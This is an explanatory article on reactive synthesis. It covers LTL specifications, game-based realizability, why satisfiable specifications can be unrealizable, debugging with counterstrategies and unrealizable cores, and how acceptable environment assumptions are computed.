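# Environment assumptions and unrealizable specifications in reactive synthesis

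## Reactive synthesis as a game between a system and its environment

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification of correct behaviour. The algorithm either returns a controller that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does or establishes that no such controller exists. Engineers have applied the method to hardware circuits, device drivers and robots. Because the algorithm treats the environment as an unrestricted adversary, its guarantee is strong, but many sensible specifications have no controller. Researchers have responded by weakening the adversary, for instance by adding assumptions about what it will do or by making some of its moves random. All these proposals start from the same model, an infinite game between a system and its environment.

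### Reactive systems and temporal logic

A reactive system, such as an air traffic control system or a communication protocol, keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs for as long as it runs. Its correctness is therefore a property of its whole history, which theorists take to be infinite. A sorting program, by contrast, reads its input, prints a result and stops, so its correctness is a relation between its input and its output.

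The standard example is the arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to a shared bus. Client 1 requests the bus by raising the signal $r_1$, and the arbiter grants it by raising $g_1$; $r_2$ and $g_2$ do the same for client 2. At each discrete time step, every signal is either true or false. The requests are inputs, which the environment chooses, and the grants are outputs, which the system chooses. A specification is the set of infinite input-output sequences that count as correct.

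Designers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 as a language for describing programs. LTL adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Holds at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | $X g_1$: client 1 has the bus at the next step |
| $F\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $F g_1$: client 1 gets the bus sooner or later |
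| $G\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $G\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2)$: the clients never have the bus together |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $r_1\,U\,g_1$: client 1 keeps asking until it gets the bus, and it does get it |
| $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ (weak until) | $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds, or $\varphi$ holds forever | $\neg g_1\,W\,r_1$: client 1 gets no grant before its first request, which may never come |

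The operators can be nested. For example, $G(r_1 \to F g_1)$ means that every request from client 1 is granted, at the same step or later. $GF g_1$ means that client 1 gets the bus infinitely often, since at every step there is a grant at that step or later, and $FG g_1$ means that client 1 has the bus permanently from some step on. The full arbiter specification is the conjunction of $G\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2)$, $G(r_1 \to F g_1)$ and $G(r_2 \to F g_2)$.

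Mutual exclusion is a safety property, while the two response conditions are liveness properties. Every sequence that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation is correct. For example, if both clients ever hold the bus at once, nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can violate, because every beginning has some correct continuation. $G(r_1 \to F g_1)$ is a liveness property because a grant may still come however long the client has waited. Adding a deadline can turn a response condition into a safety property, as in $G(r_1 \to g_1 \vee X g_1)$, which requires a grant in the same step or the next. Other formulas combine both kinds of property. For example, $r_1\,U\,g_1$ is equivalent to the conjunction of the safety property $r_1\,W\,g_1$ and the liveness property $F g_1$.

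### From Church's problem to the adversarial environment

The synthesis question is older than temporal logic. Alonzo Church posed it at a 1957 summer institute on symbolic logic, which led to his *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). He asked for a procedure that takes a logical requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs and either constructs a circuit that meets it or determines that none exists. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces two solutions to the end of the 1960s. Büchi and Landweber recast the problem as an infinite game in which one player picks inputs and the other picks outputs. Rabin represented a controller as an infinite tree that branches over the possible inputs and carries the chosen output at each node. He built automata that accept exactly the trees in which every branch meets the requirement, so a controller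 exists if the automaton accepts any tree. Both solutions started from a logic whose translation into automata is nonelementary, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the size of the resulting automata.

Translation from LTL required far less computation, and work on synthesis from temporal logic began in earnest around 1981, though its first test for whether a specification could be implemented was too weak. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that Wolper and Emerson, each working in a different temporal logic, took a specification to be implementable exactly when it is satisfiable. A specification is satisfiable if at least one infinite sequence meets it, but that sequence fixes the inputs as well as the outputs. For the arbiter, it might be a loop in which client 1 asks for the bus, receives it and gives it back, after which client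 2 does the same. A controller that follows this loop has no response for a client that asks out of turn. Pnueli judged that such solutions work only when the environment cooperates fully, and Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, also criticize the early attempts for ignoring the adversary. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, explain that satisfiability is the right test for a closed system, which has no outside inputs, while an open system needs the stronger property of realizability.

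Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, set the standard that the field has followed since, which requires a controller to meet its specification in every environment, including a hostile one. The controller must choose each output without knowing future inputs, so it is not enough for every input sequence to have some output sequence that satisfies the specification. For example, $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$ requires the output at each step to equal the next input. Every input sequence has exactly one output sequence that satisfies this formula, but a controller would have to know the next input in advance to produce it. A year earlier, *A framework for the synthesis of reactive modules* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1988) had expressed the right condition in a branching-time logic. For input $x$, output $y$ and specification $\varphi(x,y)$, a program exists exactly when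 $(\forall x)(\exists y)A\varphi(x,y)$ is valid over all tree models, where $A$ means "on all paths". In a tree, two futures that share a past also share the outputs along that past, so those outputs cannot depend on later inputs.

### Game graphs, strategies and winning regions

The same condition can be expressed as a game. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) defines a game graph as a finite set of states connected by edges, with at least one edge leaving each state. Each state belongs to either the system or the environment, and the owner of the current state picks the edge to follow. The resulting infinite path is called a play. A player's strategy is a function that maps each history ending in one of that player's states to the next state. A strategy is winning from a given state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy meets the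 player's objective, whatever the opponent does. A player's winning region is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy.

The simplest objective is reachability, which requires the play to visit some target state at least once. For example, a delivery robot may have to reach a loading bay. The robot is the system, and the people who operate the door and the lift are part of the environment.

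| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| hall | system | door, lift |
| door | environment | door (stays shut), bay (opens) |
| lift | environment | landing, bay |
| landing | system | door, bay |
| bay (target) | system | bay |

The solution works backwards from the target, starting with the set $T_0 = \{\text{bay}\}$ and enlarging it in rounds. Each round adds a system state if at least one of its moves leads into the current set, since the system can choose that move. It adds an environment state only if all of that state's moves lead into the set, since the environment would otherwise choose one that doesn't.

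The first round adds the landing to the set, because the robot can go straight from there to the bay. It does not add the lift, because the lift may stop at the landing, which was not in the set when the round began. The second round adds the lift, since both of its destinations are now in the set. The third round adds the hall, because it has a move to the lift. The fourth round adds nothing, so the iteration stops. The door is left out because only one of its two moves leads to the bay, and the other leads back to the door, which is not in the set.

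The system's winning region is therefore the bay, the landing, the lift and the hall. The rounds also give the winning strategy, in which the robot takes the lift from the hall and goes directly to the bay from the landing. *Games on Graphs* (2024) defines the rank of a state as the stage at which it joined the winning region. Each move in this strategy leads to a state of lower rank, so the robot reaches the bay from the hall in at most three moves. The strategy is memoryless because each move depends only on the current state. For a graph with $m$ edges, the whole computation takes time proportional to $m$.

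The door is a losing state because of a single play, the one in which the operator never opens it. If the operator opened it even once, after any number of refusals, the robot could get through. The state is still losing, because a winning strategy has to succeed on every play.

The same calculation shows that the environment wins from every state outside the region. A system state outside the region has no move into it, since otherwise the state would have been added. An environment state outside the region has at least one move that stays outside, and by always choosing such a move the environment keeps the play away from the target forever. So from every state exactly one of the players has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. If the system has no winning strategy, then for each system strategy there is an environment strategy that defeats it, possibly a different one each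 time. Determinacy guarantees a single environment strategy that defeats them all. It also holds for the games that arise from LTL, so every unrealizable LTL specification has a counterstrategy, an environment strategy under which every system behaviour violates the specification.

### From a formula to a controller

To use such games for synthesis, an algorithm has to turn the formula into a graph. It does this using an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts or rejects it. For one client and the formula $G(r \to F g)$, Finkbeiner's automaton has two states, $p$ when no request is waiting and $q$ when one is. A step with a request and no grant leads from $p$ to $q$, any step with a grant leads to $p$, and every other step leaves the state unchanged. The automaton accepts if the run visits $p$ infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition.

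The game splits each step of the automaton into two moves. The system first decides whether to grant, the environment then decides whether to request, and the two choices determine the next automaton state. The system wins by always granting, because the play then never reaches $q$. The resulting controller has one state and a constant output. Finkbeiner points out that the two-client specification has an almost equally simple solution, which is to alternate grants between the clients and ignore their requests. The formula does not require a request to precede a grant. The algorithm guarantees that the controller satisfies the specification as written, but not that it meets requirements the designer intended and left out.

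For an arbitrary LTL formula the procedure runs as follows.

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. This automaton is in general nondeterministic: the same input may allow several next states, and a sequence counts as accepted if some series of choices works out.
2. Convert it into a deterministic automaton, which has one next state for each input. The price is a more complicated acceptance condition, usually a parity condition. Every state carries a number, and a run is accepting if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.
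3. Split each transition into a system move and an environment move, which gives a parity game.
4. Solve the game. If the initial state lies outside the system's winning region, the specification is unrealizable.
5. Otherwise take a winning strategy and read it as a finite-state controller. Parity games always have memoryless winning strategies, so the controller needs no states beyond those of the deterministic automaton.

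The method fails without the second step. In a nondeterministic automaton, the right choice of next state can depend on inputs that have not yet arrived, and in a game the environment picks those inputs after seeing the choice. Bloem and colleagues give a small automaton that accepts every sequence, yet the system loses the game built from it.

The order of moves within a step also matters. A Moore machine chooses its output from its current state before reading that step's input, while a Mealy machine reads the input first. A Mealy machine can satisfy $G(g \leftrightarrow r)$, "grant exactly when there is a request", by copying the input, but no Moore machine can, because the environment sees the output and picks the opposite input. Because the two kinds differ by a delay of one step, a formula has a Mealy machine exactly when the formula with every output $g$ replaced by $X g$ has a Moore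 machine. An algorithm for either kind therefore works for both. If the system is a Moore machine, the environment is a Mealy machine, and vice versa.

### The cost of synthesis

For a formula of length $n$, the Büchi automaton can have $2^{O(n)}$ states, because each state records which parts of the formula still have to come true. Making it deterministic adds a second exponential, giving $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states and $2^{O(n)}$ priorities, the numbers used in the parity condition. Known methods solve a parity game in time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of priorities, so the total running time is also $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. For scale, $2^{2^n}$ is about four billion when $n = 5$, and each further increase of $n$ by one squares it.

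No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because Rosner proved a matching lower bound. LTL synthesis is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. For some formulas, even the smallest controller has doubly exponential size, so writing it down takes doubly exponential time. Checking an existing system against an LTL formula is much easier and needs only polynomial space. According to Pnueli, the 2EXPTIME result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. Interest revived around 2005, partly because of algorithms that search for small controllers first and partly because of restricted classes of formulas, such as GR(1), that are easier to solve.

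Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to the difficulty of the formulas people write. At the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, where tools had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each problem, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 LTL specifications. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) outperforms the competition's tools on the same problems by having large reasoning models write the controller in a hardware description language and correct it using errors returned by a model checker. In this collection, 458 specifications are known to be realizable and 419 unrealizable.

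## Why satisfiable specifications can be unrealizable

A satisfiable specification can be unrealizable because the system controls only the outputs. An output sequence $y$ is a correct answer to an infinite input sequence $x$ if $\varphi(x,y)$ holds. An unrealizable specification can fail in three ways, depending on how many input sequences have a correct answer.

| Failure | Input sequences with a correct answer | Example |
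|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | none | $g \wedge \neg g$ |
| Dependence on the environment's goodwill | some, but not all | an arbiter whose client can keep cancelling |
| Need for foresight | all, but finding the answer requires knowledge of later inputs | $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$ |

Every unrealizable specification belongs to exactly one row. A satisfiability check detects contradictions and nothing else.

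### Foresight

The formula $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$ requires each output $g$ to equal the next input $r$, which takes what Pnueli called clairvoyance. The environment's counterstrategy is to set each next input to the opposite of the current output, so the system's first output violates the formula. Two input sequences are enough to prove that no controller exists. In both, $r$ is false at step 0, but at step 1 it is true in one and false in the other. A controller has seen the same input in both cases at step 0, so it must choose the same output, which is wrong for one of them.

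The specification remains unrealizable if $G$ is replaced with $F$, even though $F(g \leftrightarrow X r)$ requires only one correct guess. The formula could describe a robot that tries one of two doors at each step, while an operator unlocks exactly one of them a moment later. The operator can defeat any robot by always unlocking the other door, but no finite list of input sequences rules out every strategy for the robot. Given such a list, the robot can wait until the inputs so far match only one sequence on it, and then choose the door that this sequence unlocks next. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) uses an argument of this kind to show that a set of input sequences that rules out every controller may have to be infinite. Although the operator looks malicious, the robot still fails for lack of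 foresight, since it would get through at once if it had the unlocking schedule in advance.

### Goodwill

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that they simplified from a hardware specification they had found particularly hard to analyse. An arbiter has the inputs req and cancel and the output grant, and it must satisfy two formulas:

$$G(\text{req} \to X F\,\text{grant})$$

$$G((\text{cancel} \vee \text{grant}) \to X \neg\text{grant})$$

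The first formula requires a grant at some step after every request. The second forbids a grant at the step after a cancellation or another grant. Each formula is realizable by itself, because a controller that always grants satisfies the first and one that never grants satisfies the second. Together they are satisfiable, for instance by a trace with one request at step 0, no cancellations, and one grant at step 1.

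The counterstrategy ignores the outputs:

- At step 0, set req and cancel to true.
- At every later step, set req to false and cancel to true.

Cancel is true at every step, and each time it rules out a grant at the next step, so grant must be false from step 1 onward. But the first formula requires a grant at step 1 or later. So no output sequence is correct for this input sequence, and knowing the inputs in advance would not help.

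Pnueli's arbiter fails for a similar reason. Its protocol does not let the arbiter withdraw a grant until the client lowers its request, so a client that never lowers it keeps the other client waiting forever.

In *SAT–Based Bounded Strong Satisfiability Checking of Reactive System Specifications*, Shimakawa, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2013) test for strong satisfiability before attempting the full realizability check. A specification is strongly satisfiable if, for every input sequence, some output sequence satisfies it. The test catches specifications that need a cooperative environment, but not those that are unrealizable only because the system would have to know future inputs. It is EXPSPACE-complete, which is thought to be easier than 2EXPTIME-complete realizability, and many unrealizable specifications from practice fail it. The failures also tend to show up on simple inputs. For a three-floor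 lift specification, a search limited to input sequences that settle into a loop within two steps found a fault in 0.13 seconds, while the realizability checker Lily had no answer after an hour.

### Specifications that constrain the environment

In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (1989), Abadi, Lamport and Wolper trace unrealizability to the single mistake of specifying the behaviour of something the implementor does not control. They argue that a specification is unrealizable if and only if it constrains the environment.

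The arbiter's formulas constrain the environment even though neither is written as a requirement on the client. If a request arrives at step $t$, the first formula requires a grant at some step $s \geq t+1$, and the second allows that grant only if cancel was false at step $s-1$. Together they imply $G(\text{req} \to F\neg\text{cancel})$, a condition on the inputs alone. The foresight example, $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, instead permits every input sequence but forbids the environment to react to an output by choosing the opposite input.

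Abadi and colleagues consider it easy in principle to test whether a safety property is unrealizable, by looking for a sequence of states in which the environment makes the bad thing happen. The search must count only violations that the environment can force, or it will also reject realizable properties. One example is "the client never presses the button after the lamp has been lit", where the system controls the lamp. The client can violate this property only if the system lights the lamp, so a system that leaves the lamp off satisfies it in every environment.

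If the environment can force a violation of a safety property, and each player has finitely many moves per step, then it can do so within a fixed number of steps. The system's possible responses to the environment's counterstrategy form a tree, with each branch ending where the violation occurs. Every branch is finite and every node has finitely many children, so the whole tree is finite by König's lemma. This tree is a finite proof that the safety specification is unrealizable. The arbiter's failure, however, involves a liveness property, and no finite run demonstrates it. However long the client has been cancelling, it could still stop, and the arbiter could then grant the request.

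In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for finite proofs that a shield, a component that overrides an agent's unsafe actions, is unrealizable. In their example, the environment chooses an integer $x$ at each step and the system answers with an integer $y$. If $x < 2$, the next $y$ must be greater than 1; if $x \geq 2$, the current $y$ must be less than $x$. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system's second $y$ must be an integer strictly between 1 and 2, which doesn't exist. The method finds such inputs by expanding the specification over $k$ steps and using a solver to look for inputs that lead to a violation whatever the system outputs. Finding them proves the specification unrealizable, but if the search fails, the environment may still win with inputs that depend on the system's moves, or in more than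 $k$ steps.

### What the unrestricted adversary is granted

Realizability requires the system to win against an environment with the following powers:

- It can choose any combination of input values at any step, whether or not a real client, sensor or person would ever produce it.
- It knows the whole history of inputs and outputs when it moves.
- It has unlimited memory, so its choice may depend on every detail of that history.
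- It has no goal except the system's failure. The client in the arbiter example gives up its own grant by cancelling forever, and this costs the adversary nothing.
- It is not subject to probabilities. One violating play makes a strategy fail, even if the play would have probability zero under any realistic model.

For LTL specifications, the adversary doesn't need unlimited memory. Parity games have memoryless winning strategies, so whenever a counterstrategy exists, a finite-state machine can carry one out.

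Advance knowledge of the controller is not on the list, and because of determinacy it would add nothing.

The environment also cannot take away the system's turn, although it can in the model that Abadi and colleagues use. In that model, even the requirement that a register eventually equals 1 is unrealizable, because the environment can keep acting forever and never let the system write to the register.

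### Environment strategies and input sequences

Some definitions of a winning strategy require the system to win against all environment strategies, and others against all input sequences. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021), for example, uses input sequences. The two definitions agree for a fixed system strategy $f$.

If $f$ succeeds against every environment strategy, then it succeeds on every input sequence $x$, because playing $x$ regardless of the outputs is itself an environment strategy. Conversely, suppose that $f$ succeeds on every input sequence, and let $e$ be any environment strategy. Together $f$ and $e$ determine a single play, with some input sequence $x$. The outputs of $f$ depend only on its inputs, so the play is the same as when the environment plays $x$ regardless of the outputs. Since $f$ succeeds on $x$, it succeeds against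 $e$.

The ability to react therefore helps the environment only when a single environment has to defeat every controller, not when it faces one fixed controller. If the environment could not see the outputs in $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, every controller would still fail on some input sequence, so the specification would still be unrealizable. But no single sequence would defeat all controllers, because for each sequence some controller happens to produce the correct outputs. Determinacy would fail, and there would be no counterstrategy to show the engineer.

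Knowing the environment's strategy is different from knowing its inputs. A designer who knows the input sequence can satisfy $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, but one who knows only that the environment will always choose the opposite of the last output cannot, because changing the outputs changes the inputs. Abadi and colleagues prove that for a very broad class of specifications, including everything expressible in LTL, a specification is realizable exactly when it can be satisfied in each deterministic environment that is known in advance. They use the axiom of choice to construct exceptions, but consider all the ones they know of to be artificial.

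### Smaller sets of environments

Let $E$ be a set of environment strategies, and say that a system strategy $f$ wins against $E$ if the play of $f$ against each $e \in E$ satisfies the specification. If $f$ wins against $E$ and $E' \subseteq E$, then $f$ also wins against $E'$, because every $e \in E'$ is in $E$.

Shrinking the set of possible environments keeps every realizable specification realizable and may make others realizable too. This monotonicity is the reason for designing against the worst case. A controller that satisfies its specification against an unrestricted adversary can be designed without knowing where it will run, and later discoveries about the environment cannot invalidate its guarantee as long as the model's inputs and outputs are right.

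A controller that wins against every environment in a restricted set $E'$ can still lose to an environment outside it. For example, an arbiter that grants at every second step wins against all clients that never cancel, but loses to the client that always cancels. If $E'$ is empty, every controller wins, including one that does nothing.

### Finding the cause

No program can implement an unrealizable specification, so an engineer has nothing to run to see what goes wrong. In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) let the engineer play against the counterstrategy. The tool supplies the inputs and the engineer tries to supply correct outputs. The engineer presumably has some implementation in mind, and by playing it and losing, finds out where it fails.

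Large counterstrategies are hard to follow, so the tool also looks for a countertrace, a fixed input sequence for which no output satisfies the specification. Requesting once and always cancelling is a countertrace for the arbiter, but none exists when the only problem is that the system cannot foresee inputs. Deciding whether a countertrace exists can require an exponentially larger automaton, so the tool uses a heuristic that tracks every state the game could be in and picks an input that the counterstrategy allows in all of them. If no such input exists, the heuristic fails.

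Before the game begins, the tool reduces the specification to an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that is unrealizable as a whole but becomes realizable if any one is removed. *Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2008) had formally defined such minimal explanations. The search for a core relies on another monotonicity fact, that an unrealizable specification stays unrealizable when a guarantee is added. An algorithm can therefore try deleting guarantees, one at a time or in large groups, and keep each deletion that leaves the specification unrealizable.

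Könighofer and colleagues introduced errors into a bus arbiter and a buffer, then tested the tool on them. Minimization removed 85% of the formulas on average. The heuristic found a countertrace in about 80% of cases before minimization and in all cases after it.

In one example, a user wanted a signal called START to stay low while a certain input kept changing. Adding this requirement made the specification unrealizable. The core consisted of the new requirement and three of the original guarantees: the bus starts with master 0, it can pass to another master only when START is high, and master 1 must not wait forever. In the countertrace, the input keeps changing while master 1 keeps requesting the bus.

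Unrealizable specifications that people write unaided often have more than one core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) examined 227 specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots. Forty were unrealizable, and of these, 28 had more than one core and four had at least a hundred. A typical core contained about a fifth of the guarantees, roughly 5 out of 25. The study did not test whether engineers find cores helpful.

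Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem use the running example of a lift that serves three floors, whose specification has six unrealizable cores. One core consists of three guarantees: the lift starts on the first floor, it never moves up unless someone has pressed a button, and it visits the second floor infinitely often. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor. A repair has to break every core. The only guarantee that all six share is the ban on moving up without a request, so weakening any other single guarantee would leave the specification unrealizable. *Debugging Formal Specifications* (2013), a later version of their work, describes how to compute such repair candidates automatically, as minimal sets that contain at least one member of every core.

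These methods locate the conflict, but the choice of repair depends on what the designer wants. The lift's designer could let the lift move without a request, or keep all the guarantees and add an environment assumption, such as that passengers on every floor keep pressing the buttons. The arbiter's designer could likewise assume that the client does not cancel forever.

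## What makes an environment assumption acceptable

Adding an assumption $A$ to an unrealizable specification $S$ replaces $S$ with the implication $A \to S$, so the system has to satisfy $S$ only on plays where $A$ holds. The assumption is sufficient if $A \to S$ is realizable.

Sufficiency is too easy to satisfy to be the only test. The assumption "false" is sufficient for every specification, because an implication with a false premise is true. $S$ itself is also sufficient, since every play satisfies $S \to S$. Chatterjee and colleagues give a less obvious example, the specification $\text{out}\,U\,\text{in}$, which requires the system to keep its output high until an input arrives. This is unrealizable because the input may never arrive. The assumption $F\,\text{in}$ is a sensible repair, since the system can then hold the output high and wait. But $F\,\text{out}$ is also sufficient,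 because the system can make the assumption false by keeping the output low forever, and then it no longer has to meet the specification.

They therefore require the assumption to be environment-realizable, meaning that some environment strategy makes $A$ true whatever the system does. $F\,\text{in}$ meets this requirement, while "false" and $F\,\text{out}$ do not. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) builds in a similar requirement by defining an assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies.

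If a specification $S$ is contradictory, no environment-realizable assumption $A$ can make $A \to S$ realizable. Suppose a controller that wins $A \to S$ plays against an environment that guarantees $A$. The resulting play satisfies both formulas and therefore $S$, so $S$ is satisfiable.

An assumption can be useless even if the environment can satisfy it. In the foresight example $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, the environment can satisfy the whole specification $S$ by copying each output into its next input. $S$ itself is then allowed as an assumption, and every controller counts as correct. An acceptable assumption should also leave the environment as much freedom as possible.

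### Candidate assumptions for the arbiter

Chatterjee and colleagues compare several assumptions about the client of their arbiter. The arbiter must grant at some step after every request, but never right after a cancellation or another grant. The last two assumptions use the abbreviation $\xi = \text{req} \to X F(\neg\text{cancel} \vee \text{grant})$.

| Assumption | What the client must do | What is wrong with it |
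|---|---|---|
| $\psi_1 = G\neg\text{cancel}$ | never cancel | forbids all cancellations |
| $\psi_2 = GF\neg\text{cancel}$ | stop cancelling again and again | binds a client that has requested nothing |
| $\psi_3 = G(\text{req} \to F\neg\text{cancel})$ | not cancel in the step of a request or in some later one | not sufficient |
| $\psi_4 = G(\text{req} \to XF\neg\text{cancel})$ | not cancel in some step after each request | binds a client that already has its grant |
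| $\psi_5 = G\xi$ | the same, unless a grant arrives | still binds the client after the arbiter has broken its own rules |
| $\psi_6 = \xi\,W\,(\xi \wedge (\text{cancel} \vee \text{grant}) \wedge X\,\text{grant})$ | the same as $\psi_5$, until the arbiter makes a forbidden grant | none of these faults |

The failure of $\psi_3$ depends on a single step, in which the arbiter chooses its output before it reads the inputs. At step 0 the client requests without cancelling, which already satisfies $\psi_3$ for that request.

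- If the arbiter grants at step 1, the client makes a second request in that step, again without cancelling, and then cancels forever. The grant at step 1 rules out one at step 2, and the cancellations rule out all later ones, so the second request gets no answer.
- If the arbiter does not grant at step 1, the client cancels from that step on, and the first request gets no answer.

The extra $X$ in $\psi_4$ closes this gap. Under $\psi_4$ the arbiter can win by granting whenever its rules allow. Suppose a request comes at step $t$, and let $s$ be the first later step without a cancellation. Either a grant has come by step $s$, or the arbiter can grant at step $s+1$. This strategy also wins under $\psi_5$, by nearly the same argument. It wins under $\psi_6$ because it never makes a forbidden grant and so never releases the client.

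The choice among the five sufficient assumptions matters, even though one controller wins under all of them, because a synthesis algorithm may return any controller that satisfies $A \to S$. Under $\psi_1$, it may return the arbiter that simply grants at every second step. A weaker assumption, one that allows more plays, excludes controllers that ignore the cancel signal.

### Why there is no unique weakest assumption

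The five sufficient assumptions form a chain from $\psi_1$ to $\psi_6$, each weaker than the one before. In general, weakening an assumption can lead in several directions. Suppose that the system controls a lamp, out, and that the inputs $\text{in}_1$ and $\text{in}_2$ signal the arrival of two couriers. The specification is

$$(\text{out}\,U\,\text{in}_1) \vee (\neg\text{out}\,U\,\text{in}_2)$$

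A specification may have no unique weakest sufficient assumption, meaning a weakest one that makes it realizable. Suppose a system must keep a lamp on until courier 1 arrives or keep it off until courier 2 arrives. The assumption $F\,\text{in}_1$, that courier 1 eventually arrives, is sufficient because the system can leave the lamp on. Likewise, $F\,\text{in}_2$ is sufficient because the system can leave the lamp off. A unique weakest assumption would have to be at least as weak as $F\,\text{in}_1 \vee F\,\text{in}_2$, but this disjunction is not sufficient. If the system turns the lamp on at the first step, the environment can violate the specification by sending only courier 2, one step later. If the lamp starts off, the environment can do the same with courier 1.

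Comparing assumptions by the plays they allow can also reward the wrong one. Consider $G(\text{in} \to X\,\text{out}) \wedge G(\text{out} \to X\neg\text{out})$, which the system cannot satisfy if the input is high twice in a row. The natural assumption is $G(\text{in} \to X\neg\text{in})$. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that adding an alternative makes it weaker while keeping it sufficient and environment-realizable:

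$$G(\text{in} \to X\neg\text{in}) \vee F(\neg\text{in} \wedge X\,\text{out})$$

The new part holds if the system ever raises its output without an input in the previous step. The system would then have to satisfy $S$ even if the environment raises the input twice in a row. The "weaker" assumption therefore prevents the system from ever safely raising its output unprompted, instead of restricting the environment.

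### Computing an assumption in two steps

Because of these difficulties, Chatterjee and colleagues compute assumptions from the game graph, by restricting only the moves that belong to the environment.

The first step finds the cooperative winning region, the set of states from which the two players could satisfy the objective by cooperating. The assumption forbids every environment edge that leaves this region, since success is impossible after such a move. In the example above, a high output must be followed by a low output, and a high input must be followed by a high output. Raising the input while the output is high therefore leaves the region, so the assumption forbids it as long as the system has made no mistake of its own. Finding the region and its outgoing edges takes polynomial time, even for parity objectives.

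This set of edges is the unique smallest one that keeps the system safe whichever state in the region it starts from, without removing an edge that a successful play could use. The 2008 paper also claims uniqueness for a single starting state, but *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) gives a counterexample. In it, the system chooses output $o_1$ or $o_2$ and stays safe only if the environment answers with the input of the same number. Forbidding the wrong answer to either output is enough, because the system can then choose that output. The algorithm forbids both wrong answers, which is more than the system needs from the starting state.

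The second step handles liveness. In the delivery robot's game, the door is a losing state inside the cooperative region, so the first step forbids nothing there. The algorithm therefore makes some environment edges fair, which means that a play visiting the edge's source state infinitely often must also take the edge infinitely often. For the robot, one fair edge from the door to the bay is enough. Once the first step ensures that the system can keep the play in the region, some set of fair edges is always sufficient for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives.

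Finding a smallest such set is NP-hard, even for Büchi objectives. The proof is a reduction from 3SAT. For a formula with $n$ variables, every literal becomes an environment state with one edge to the target and one edge away from it. The environment picks a variable or a clause, and the system moves to one of its literals. Since the environment can pick any variable, each variable needs a literal whose edge to the target is fair. A set of at most $n$ fair edges can therefore cover only one literal of each variable, which gives a truth assignment. The system then wins for every clause exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

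A locally minimal set of fair edges, from which none can be dropped without the system losing, is easier to find. The algorithm first assumes that every environment edge is fair, then drops these assumptions one at a time as long as the system still wins. Each check takes quadratic time for Büchi objectives and for co-Büchi objectives, which require the play to stay in a given set from some point on. For parity objectives, the check is in NP ∩ coNP. The method replaces fair choices with random ones, which leaves the set of winning states unchanged.

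For the arbiter, the two steps produce an assumption weaker than $\psi_2$, stronger than $\psi_6$ and incomparable with $\psi_4$ and $\psi_5$. Chatterjee and colleagues could not express this assumption in LTL, so they gave it as an automaton instead. The assumption is not the weakest possible, but they used it to synthesize a working arbiter.

### Ensurable and input-only assumptions

Counting edges makes the result depend on which of a specification's many possible graphs is used. Brenguier therefore compares assumptions by the plays they allow, and avoids the problem of unprompted outputs by strengthening the condition on the environment. An assumption is ensurable if, after every finite history that has not yet ruled it out, the environment still has a strategy for satisfying it. Environment-realizability requires such a strategy only at the start of the play.

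The assumption with the added alternative $F(\neg\text{in} \wedge X\,\text{out})$ is environment-realizable but not ensurable. At the start, the environment can satisfy it by never raising the input twice in a row. Once the environment has raised the input twice in a row, the assumption can still hold, but only if the system makes an unprompted output, which the environment cannot force. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction in diagnosing robot specifications, between those whose assumptions the controller can defeat from the start and those whose assumptions it can defeat only from some later state.

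For a given controller $f$, the weakest sufficient assumption is that either the play satisfies $S$ or the system has not followed $f$. This is rarely what an engineer wants, and the system can make it true or false through its own choices. To obtain the weakest ensurable assumption for $f$, Brenguier removes the plays that reach a point where $f$ can no longer succeed even with the environment's help. The result is optimal, meaning that no weaker ensurable assumption is sufficient for any controller, exactly when no other controller dominates $f$. Given a parity automaton for the specification, an algorithm can compute one optimal ensurable assumption in exponential time, or in polynomial time with access to a parity game solver.

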